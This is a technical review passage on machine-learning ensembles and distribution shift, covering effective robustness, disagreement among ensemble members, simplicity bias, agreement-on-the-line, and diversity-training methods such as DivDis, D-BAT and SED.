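| One 18-layer Wide ResNet, width 4 | 94.3% | 68.8% |

On CINIC-10, one ensemble did slightly better than the two single networks and the other did slightly worse. An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks and the wider single network had almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%), and they scored 86.1% and 86.3% on CIFAR-10.1.

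NLL and the Brier score gave the same result. The relationship between ordinary and shifted NLL was less linear, but ensembles and single networks still overlapped.

Calibration is harder to judge this way, because a single network's ECE on ordinary data is a poor predictor of its ECE under shift, which leaves no trend to compare ensembles against. Abe and colleagues therefore also used a related measure, the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. On CINIC-10, single networks did follow a linear trend on this measure, and ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary images. On ImageNetV2, the single networks split into two groups, so the comparison is less clear, but the ensembles again had no visible advantage. Ensembles did show some advantage in ECE on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two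 datasets.

#### Mixed architectures

Networks that differ only in their seeds might be too similar to give extra robustness, so Abe and colleagues also built mixed ensembles. Each combined four randomly drawn networks with similar ordinary accuracy but different architectures, and often different training procedures. These ensembles fell on the same line too.

Mixing architectures can still improve performance under shift. The later study *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compared seed ensembles with mixed ensembles, of which it had 1,050 for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. When members had the same average NLL, the mixed ensembles generally had a lower NLL, including on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C. The two results fit together if mixing architectures improves performance on both ordinary and shifted images, which moves an ensemble along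 the line relating the two but not above it. The ImageNet comparison is weak, though, because it had only three seed ensembles.

### Does shift make members disagree more?

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images. This fits a common explanation for why ensembles should be especially robust, which is that the training data constrain the members less on unfamiliar images, so their predictions diverge and reveal that they are unreliable. But each member is also less certain on shifted images, and uncertain networks disagree more even on familiar data.

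Abe and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing ordinary and shifted images on which the ensemble members were, on average, equally uncertain. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions and found it was nearly the same on both kinds of image. The difference was about 1% for five Wide ResNets tested on CINIC-10 and for five copies of AlexNet tested on ImageNetV2.

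So shift seems to increase disagreement mainly by making each network uncertain about more images. This may also be why disagreement detected unknown classes so poorly in Xia and Bouganis's tests. An ideal Bayesian method would behave differently. In a small example with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from its training data, the variance was much higher on unfamiliar inputs even when the noise level was the same.

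The result is less consistent for synthetic corruptions. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, for instance, the members of a DenseNet ensemble disagreed considerably more than expected from their uncertainty. Such exceptions followed no clear pattern across networks or corruptions, and Abe and colleagues give more weight to the natural shifts.

### Replacing an ensemble with one larger network

If ensembles follow the same line as single networks when performance under shift is plotted against test performance, a better single network should be able to replace an ensemble. Abe and colleagues checked whether ensembles and better single networks also improve on the same images. They improved on one ResNet-18 in two ways, by averaging the predictions of four ResNet-18s and by training a single wider network. The ensemble and the wider network both reached a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and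 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

For each image, they then calculated how much each method improved on the original ResNet-18. The two methods' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Images that gained a lot from ensembling usually also gained a lot from the wider network.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18. An image that this network got badly wrong leaves room for a large gain by either method. A more informative test is whether an ensemble and a large network resemble each other as much as two ensembles or two large networks do. Abe and colleagues made these comparisons and found no significant difference, including in a second experiment with VGG-11 and CINIC-10.

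Using a single larger network instead of an ensemble doesn't necessarily save compute. Making every layer four times as wide gives a network roughly 16 times as many weights, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both, while an ensemble of four copies has only four times as many. Abe and colleagues object to the idea that an ensemble offers a kind of robustness that a single network can't. They accept that ensembling reliably improves a network and that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

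#### Why the two can be equivalent

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this result for a simplified network that predicts a number:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

The network has D hidden units. Their weights ωᵢ are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights θᵢ. When there are more hidden units than training examples, the network can fit the training data exactly, and each draw of the ωᵢ gives a different network that can do this.

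The proof shows that the average of infinitely many such networks makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide network. At finite sizes, an ensemble of M networks with D units each has the same expected prediction as one network with MD units. Averaging M independent networks divides the variance around that prediction by M, and making one network M times as wide divides it by roughly M. The ensemble and the wider network should therefore have about the same error.

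The equivalence holds separately for each input, whether it comes from the training distribution or a shifted one. It also implies that disagreement among the members measures how far a network of their size typically is from the infinitely wide one, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the prediction for a given input.

Dern and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks behaved similarly in a small experiment on house prices, where ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had roughly equal errors. But the theorem covers only networks with fixed hidden units and little or no regularization. It also assumes that all members draw their hidden units from the same distribution, much like members of a seed ensemble. If the members had different architectures, their average would generally combine several different infinitely wide networks, so the proof does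 not establish whether such an ensemble could do better.

### Pushing members apart

If natural differences between members don't give extra robustness, one could train the members to disagree more. Abe and colleagues tried this in their 2023 study by adding a reward for disagreement to the usual training loss:

loss = average loss of the members − λ × disagreement

A positive λ encourages disagreement and a negative one discourages it. The experiments covered 574 ensembles trained with four measures of disagreement. The small networks were LeNet and an 8-layer ResNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10.

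| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement encouraged | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Disagreement discouraged | 56% of 82 got worse, 40% stayed about the same | 74% of 149 stayed about the same or improved |

On full ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s was 71.5% accurate. Encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy to 71.1% with λ = 0.5 and 70.2% with λ = 0.9. Mildly discouraging disagreement made little difference (71.4%).

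#### Why it harms large networks

Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence, so they can disagree on these images only if some of them give the right class a lower probability. Suppose four members each give the right class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.01. If one member's probability drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.89 and the NLL rises to 0.11.

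Disagreement is more useful on images that all members get wrong. If four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.1 and one of them raises it to 0.5, the ensemble's NLL on that image falls from 2.30 to 1.61. The ideal method would therefore make members disagree only on images they would otherwise misclassify, but nobody knows in advance which test images those are.

Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was also true for small networks, but they make fewer confident, correct predictions, so they have fewer of these predictions to lose.

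Two further experiments support this explanation. Large networks that predict numbers, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, could benefit from being trained to make different predictions. This training did less harm to classifiers that also used label smoothing, which limits their confidence.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.1, so the lost accuracy was not offset by greater robustness to that shift. But the shift is mild, and large networks still classify about 85% of the images correctly. Under heavy corruption, far fewer predictions are both confident and correct, so the argument against encouraging ensemble members to differ should be weaker.

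### Stronger members or more varied ones?

Larger networks also tend to gain less from ensembling. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied majority-vote ensembles. They measured the gain as the percentage by which the ensemble's error is lower than its members' average error, and compared it with the members' disagreement divided by that average.

They prove that voting can't do worse than the average member if the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Roughly, images on which just under half the members are wrong must be at least as common as images on which just over half are wrong. For a competent ensemble with K classes,

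R ≥ relative reduction in error ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) R − (3K − 4)/K

where R is disagreement divided by average error. With ten classes, the lower limit is 1.8R − 2.6. If R is 1.6, voting must reduce error by at least 28%. If R is 0.9, the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is 90%, so the formula gives almost no information. Experiments are more useful in that range. The gain rose almost linearly with R in most of them, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings.

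In ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, R fell below 1 only when every member fitted the training data perfectly, and such ensembles gained much less from voting. Theisen and colleagues also tested 25 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on seven language tasks. The copies had been pretrained from different seeds and then fine-tuned, yet R was below 1 on every task and voting brought little improvement.

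The study used shifted images only to check competence, which held on CIFAR-10.1 and the corrupted CIFAR-10 images tested. Voting should therefore not make seed ensembles worse than their average member on those images, but the study doesn't show how much voting helps there.

Strength seems to matter more than variety when choosing among existing networks. In the 2023 study by Abe and colleagues, the best ensembles on both ordinary and shifted images contained the strongest members, which made very similar predictions. Mixing architectures had a comparatively small benefit, which shrank as the members improved. Among random forests, however, the best forest was also the most diverse.

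A correlation between diversity and performance is easy to misread because diversity metrics partly measure how weak the members are. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found the same problem with large language models. Kim had every group of two to four models from a pool of 30 vote on multiple-choice questions. One diversity metric, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error.

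In Kim's study, every group contained models that could correct each other's mistakes, but a vote of three beat its best member in only 10% of groups, or 19% when Kim identified the best member on separate questions. After controlling for accuracy, Kim found that groups whose members failed on the same questions gained less from voting, though the effect was modest. The study involved no distribution shift.

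### The conflict with Zaidi and colleagues

The results of Zaidi and colleagues seem to contradict this. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, ensembles of varied architectures had a slightly higher error rate on clean images than ensembles of the best architecture trained from different seeds, but their error rate was 13.8 points lower under the heaviest corruption. If accuracy under shift followed clean accuracy, the varied ensembles should have done slightly worse on the corrupted images too.

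However, Zaidi and colleagues selected a new ensemble for each corruption severity, so their results on clean and corrupted images come from different ensembles. Measuring effective robustness requires the clean and corrupted accuracies of the same ensemble.

Selection on corrupted images is probably the main reason for the conflict. Most of the 13.8 points came from choosing an architecture that handles corruption well rather than from varying the architecture. An ensemble with a single architecture can therefore do much better under corruption than its clean accuracy suggests. Abe and colleagues drew their ensemble members at random, so they could not favour networks that handle corruption well.

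The type of shift also matters. On ImageNetV2, single networks stay so close to the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under shift that few are unusually robust. Miller and colleagues and Abe and colleagues both observed that single networks scatter more widely around the line under heavy synthetic corruption, the kind of shift that Zaidi and colleagues used. There are therefore more unusually robust networks to select. Even under such corruption, randomly mixed ensembles and single networks overlapped.

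Complementary members could explain part of what remains. Unlike random draws, greedy selection picks networks that correct each other's errors. Abe and colleagues' results therefore show that mixing equally accurate architectures at random isn't enough, but choosing them carefully might still achieve more. There is little sign of this when members are chosen using only clean images. In the experiment by Premchandar and colleagues, varying the architecture instead of the weights improved clean accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

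These explanations don't explain all of the gain, since varied ensembles still beat ensembles that vary only the seed of one architecture, even when that architecture was chosen for its performance on corrupted images. Some of that advantage may come from diversity, and some from selecting several robust networks instead of one. A clearer test would choose ensembles from one pool of networks in three ways, at random, by performance on clean images, and by performance on corrupted images. It would then measure each ensemble on clean images, unseen corruptions and new photographs.

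### Members trained on other data

The evidence against effective robustness comes almost entirely from networks trained on the same data. The 78 ImageNet networks are the ones Taori and colleagues classed as standard, which excludes models trained on extra data. These experiments therefore don't show what happens when an ensemble includes a model such as CLIP.

Kumar and colleagues averaged pairs of models and found that adding a robust model, such as zero-shot CLIP, to a standard one improved accuracy far more under shift than on familiar data. This suggests that a robust model can make an ensemble more accurate under shift than its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

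But the robust member already had most of this advantage on its own. On some of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues also averaged two robust models. This pair did almost as well under shift as the mixed pair despite being less accurate on familiar data, so it was probably further above the line.

The expert ensembles of Mustafa and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because all their members learned from parts of the same large image collection. These ensembles beat the hyperparameter ensemble by more under shift than on ordinary ImageNet images. This could be a small amount of effective robustness from varied pretraining, or it could be what the line predicts, since accuracy under shift often rises faster than ordinary accuracy. Telling which would require plotting single networks with the same pretraining and checking whether the expert ensemble lies above them.

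## Does disagreement on familiar data carry over to shifted data?

For networks trained from scratch, pairs that disagree more on ordinary test images also disagree more on shifted ones, on most of the shifts studied. But if every member has learned the same misleading cue, they will fail together under shift however much they disagreed before. Lightly fine-tuned models are another exception, because their predictions can stay too similar. Training members to disagree on unfamiliar data helps when they would otherwise share a cue, but results on other shifts are mixed.

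### When every member learns the same cue

Suppose five networks are trained to tell birds from cars on photographs that always show a bird against the sky or a car on a road. Background and shape both predict the label perfectly, but background is easier to learn, so all five networks rely on it. Each follows the background except on its own random 3% of images, where it gives the other answer. The next table compares the networks on ordinary test images and on images with swapped backgrounds.

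| | Ordinary images | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| One network is right | 97% | 3% |
| Two networks disagree | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five is right | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The networks disagree equally often on ordinary images and on images with swapped backgrounds. Voting removes their random mistakes on ordinary images, but on swapped images the only correct answers are random deviations from the majority, so voting removes correct answers. This shift harms every network that uses the background, whereas the shift that D'Amour and colleagues constructed harmed one network and spared another.

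Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple cues. They call a cue simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using it. For example, colour separates white swans from most bears with almost a single straight cut, though it fails on polar bears. Shape works for nearly all the animals but needs a more complicated boundary.

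Each image in one experiment was a handwritten digit placed above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. All four architectures tested used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not affect it. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

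On synthetic data, changing the optimizer, dropout or weight decay didn't stop networks from relying on the simplest cue. Varying architectures or hyperparameters may therefore leave an ensemble with the same weakness as varying seeds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined this simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

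Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles directly on a dataset where a simple cue predicted the correct label 75% of the time and many complex cues always did. Every network relied on the simple cue and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% accuracy. On another dataset, where all the cues were equally simple, networks with different seeds relied on different cues, and ensembles of five and ten improved on their members' accuracy by about 15% and 20%.

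New seeds therefore help most when the data offer several cues of similar difficulty. These datasets are artificial, and real photographs probably fall somewhere in between. The starting point can also matter, since a network that already used the complex cues before training still relied on them to some extent afterwards. This is one reason different pretrained backbones might share fewer cues than different seeds do.

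### Making members use different cues

If new seeds don't lead to new cues, one can penalize members for using the same ones. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers together on the same image features, using

loss = sum of the members' losses + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

Here gᵢ is member i's score for the class it ranks first. Its gradient ∇gᵢ measures how much each feature affects that score. The product of two gradients is large when two members depend on the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes members to depend on different features.

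They tested this on collages of four small images: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four parts predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 networks on each test set, where chance is 50%.

| Informative part | 32 seeds | 32 networks with the penalty | Trained on that part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
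| Digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

The networks from all 32 seeds learned only the digit. With the penalty, each of the other parts was learned by some networks, and most networks were good at only one part.

This variety doesn't necessarily improve the average prediction. The diversity penalty raised the accuracy of a 64-member ensemble from 63.1% to 66.1% on photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice when the training images showed climbing on rock. But a penalty on large logits, which doesn't encourage members to differ, reached 65.2%. On the artworks in PACS, the ensemble scored 84.6% with or without the diversity penalty, though its best member improved from 85.7% to 86.8%.

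Teney and colleagues intend users to pick one member rather than average them all. This requires information about the shift, such as a few labelled examples, because a member that uses the wrong cue can do just as well on familiar data. They used the test labels to choose the best member, so their figures for it reflect a perfect choice.

### Agreement on the line

On many standard shifts, two networks' rate of agreement on familiar images predicts their rate of agreement on shifted ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured this for hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. Agreement is 100% minus disagreement, and measuring it requires no labels.

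The previous section described the line that relates accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement follows almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹ rescales a percentage using the bell curve, which makes the relationship closer to a straight line. It turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.64. The table gives each line's slope, a, and its R², the share of the variation the line explains.

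| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.70 | 0.738 | 0.41 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.37 | 0.263 | 0.38 | 0.226 |

In the first four rows, both lines fit almost perfectly and have similar slopes. In the last two, neither accuracy nor agreement on familiar images predicts its value on shifted images well. Agreement can also follow a straight line for other kinds of model, such as random forests, but it matched the accuracy line only for neural networks.

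#### Choosing members without shifted labels

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and another on 92%. The fitted line predicts agreement of 88.6% and 84.1% on CIFAR-10.1. The second pair disagrees more on both datasets, so one could tell from CIFAR-10 alone that it is the more diverse pair.

The line also holds for pairs with different architectures, so mixing architectures seems to add no diversity that appears only under these shifts. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles with mixed architectures had no greater effective robustness than other ensembles.

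We can draw only limited conclusions about ensembles from this. Baek and colleagues fitted the lines to networks of widely varying quality, and a line that fits well overall may still rank a few similar candidates in the wrong order. Agreement, like disagreement, also depends partly on how accurate the networks are, and it can't show which network is right when they differ.

Unlabelled shifted images can still be used to check whether networks' agreement on shifted data follows a line when plotted against their agreement on familiar data. If it does, choosing ensemble members by their accuracy and disagreement on familiar data is reasonable. Baek and colleagues also used this line to estimate each network's accuracy on shifted data without labels. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNetV2, but about 5 on the wildlife and cancer images.

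This check can fail when networks rely on the same cue. In the bird example, two networks agree on 94.2% of images both before and after the backgrounds change, while their accuracy falls from 97% to 3%. High agreement on shifted images can mean either that the networks are correct or that they are making the same mistakes.

### Which differences survive light fine-tuning?

Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model can agree too much under distribution shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways to make them differ: starting the output layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training each model on its own random 10% of the data.

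Only giving models different output layers reliably kept agreement on the same line as accuracy. With the other two methods, models agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen. The methods differed most when the pretrained network stayed frozen and only the output layer was trained, and less when the whole network was trained. Networks trained from scratch for many epochs followed the line whichever method was used to make them differ.

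The table shows the same effect in estimates of performance on shifted data. Each estimate relies on the agreement line, so it is inaccurate when the models agree too much. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the true score. The first column is for a frozen CLIP model, and the others are for fully fine-tuned language models.

| What varies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
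|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The starting weights of the output layer probably matter for a frozen network because light training stops before their effect disappears. The loss of a linear classifier has a single lowest point, so longer training of that layer might remove much of this diversity.

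Ramé and colleagues' results on artworks are consistent with this, because giving each member its own initial output layer improved their prediction ensembles. The agreement study measured only whether its models disagreed by the expected amount, not whether they made better ensembles.

The study also compared different pretrained language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama. After fine-tuning, all the models fell on one line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on familiar data, and agreement between pairs of different models followed a matching line. The study suggests that their pretraining texts were fairly similar. Image backbones can follow different accuracy lines, as CLIP and networks trained only on ImageNet do, so accuracy and disagreement on familiar data are a less reliable guide to how a mixture of image backbones will perform under shift.

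### Training members to disagree on unfamiliar data

Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement on the training images harmed large networks, which need to agree on images they already classify correctly. Several methods avoid this conflict by rewarding disagreement on other data instead.

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains members to fit the training labels while making different predictions on unlabelled images from the shifted data. It then uses a small number of labelled shifted examples to identify the best member.

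*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, which also requires unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. In its simplest version, one network trains normally and a second learns to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. If the first network's top class has probability p and the second gives that class q, the penalty is

−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

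If both networks give "bird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. Unlabelled photographs of birds on roads would let the second network reduce the penalty by using shape instead of background.

#### Disagreeing on noise

*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) rewards ensemble members for giving different logits to generated images of random pixels, so the method needs no extra photographs. With two members, the reward is log(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity of their logits, and it is highest when c is zero.

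They compared this with plain seed ensembles of five 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, clean | ECE, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 93.6% | 54.3% | 0.023 | 0.170 |
| Disagreement on noise | 93.3% | 57.9% | 0.022 | 0.134 |

The method clearly helped under heavy corruption and reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. Three other methods, which encourage disagreement on the training images, changed accuracy under heavy corruption by less than a point. One of the three was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.126.

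The comparison has two weaknesses. Images of random pixels look more like some of the test corruptions than ordinary photographs do, so each network may simply have become more robust to noise. Mehrtens and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each severity using labelled test images, so the ECE figures are probably better than they would be in practice.

#### Disagreeing on difficult training images

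*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* introduced SED, a method that needs no data beyond the training set. It trains members to disagree mainly on training images that are hard for the ensemble. To save computation, it increases disagreement between only one random pair of members at each step.

The main experiment used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with all but its last two layers frozen during training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNets get them wrong. One network scored 37.9%.

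| Ensemble | Extra unlabelled images | 5 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | None | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Hyperparameters | None | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| DivDis | ImageNet-R | 36.3% | Not trained |
| D-BAT | ImageNet-R | 37.8% | Not trained |
| SED | None | 43.0% | 50.6% |

With 50 members, varying hyperparameters beat varying seeds by 3.7 points, but there was no difference with five members. Varying hyperparameters rarely helps more than varying seeds under shift. It may have done so here because new seeds change little when most of the network is frozen.

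SED did better than either, but its advantage depended on the kind of shift. With 50 members, it scored 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 48.5% for varied hyperparameters. Under the heaviest corruption, the two were almost equal, at 39.4% and 39.0%. SED was less accurate than varied hyperparameters on ordinary images, at 83.7% compared with 85.5%.

It isn't clear that disagreement caused the improvement. When SED pushed all five members apart at every step instead of one random pair, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 42.4% to 37.6%, lower than with plain seeds. The random pairing therefore seems essential, and the paper notes that it sometimes creates diversity even without a reward for disagreement. With a ResNet-18 as the frozen network, SED was no more accurate than seeds on ordinary or shifted images.

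The results are more consistent on Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, where most waterbirds in the training images appear on water and most land birds on land. The score is accuracy on the worst group, where bird and background may not match. Ensembles that varied only the random seed scored 72.0%, DivDis and D-BAT both scored 78.3%, and SED scored 80.6%.

The best single member from DivDis scored 87.2%, almost nine points above its ensemble. Averaging includes members that use the background, so picking one good member can work better. But reaching 87.2% requires knowing which member is best.

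SED also improved the detection of unknown classes. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, AUROC was 0.911 for varied seeds, 0.923 for varied hyperparameters and 0.941 for SED with a score based on disagreement. This version of SED lost 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy. Increasing disagreement further gave the best detection of corrupted images but reduced ordinary accuracy to 1%.

### Adding variation around each seed

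Variation can also improve performance on shifted data while harming it on familiar data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) replaced each member of a seed ensemble with a Bayesian neural network, which adds variation around that member's solution.

Across several datasets, architectures and Bayesian methods, plain seed ensembles consistently did better than Bayesian ensembles on familiar data once they were large enough. The Bayesian ensembles did better on out-of-distribution measures, but in exchange performed worse on familiar data.

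### Is disagreement on the shifted data itself a better guide?

Measuring disagreement directly on shifted data removes the need to assume that it carries over from familiar data, but it still doesn't show which ensemble member to trust. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studies this problem for regression models. It combines five types of model, including a random forest and a small neural network, and tests them on 12 shifts across time, place and other conditions.

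One study compared a single weighted average for all inputs with one that uses different weights in different regions of the input space. Disagreement between models on the shifted data had almost no relation to the gain from regional weights, with a rank correlation of 0.02. Estimating the gain directly from about 200 labelled shifted examples gave a correlation of 0.98.

In a controlled experiment, making the models more different reduced the error of the best single average by 0.058, but that of the best regional average by only 0.022. This suggests that general diversity mostly helps ordinary averaging. Regional weights help when different models stay accurate in different regions, which cannot be inferred from disagreement alone.

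The models in the study differ in type, so the study doesn't compare seeds with other sources of diversity. It does show that adjusting an ensemble to a shift with too little evidence is risky. In a later test on four new shifts, 40 of 72 attempts to replace the single average with a more flexible combination increased the error, in one case to 30 times that of the single average. A check on 92 further labelled examples rejected all the harmful replacements and kept two that reduced the error by 11% and 16%.
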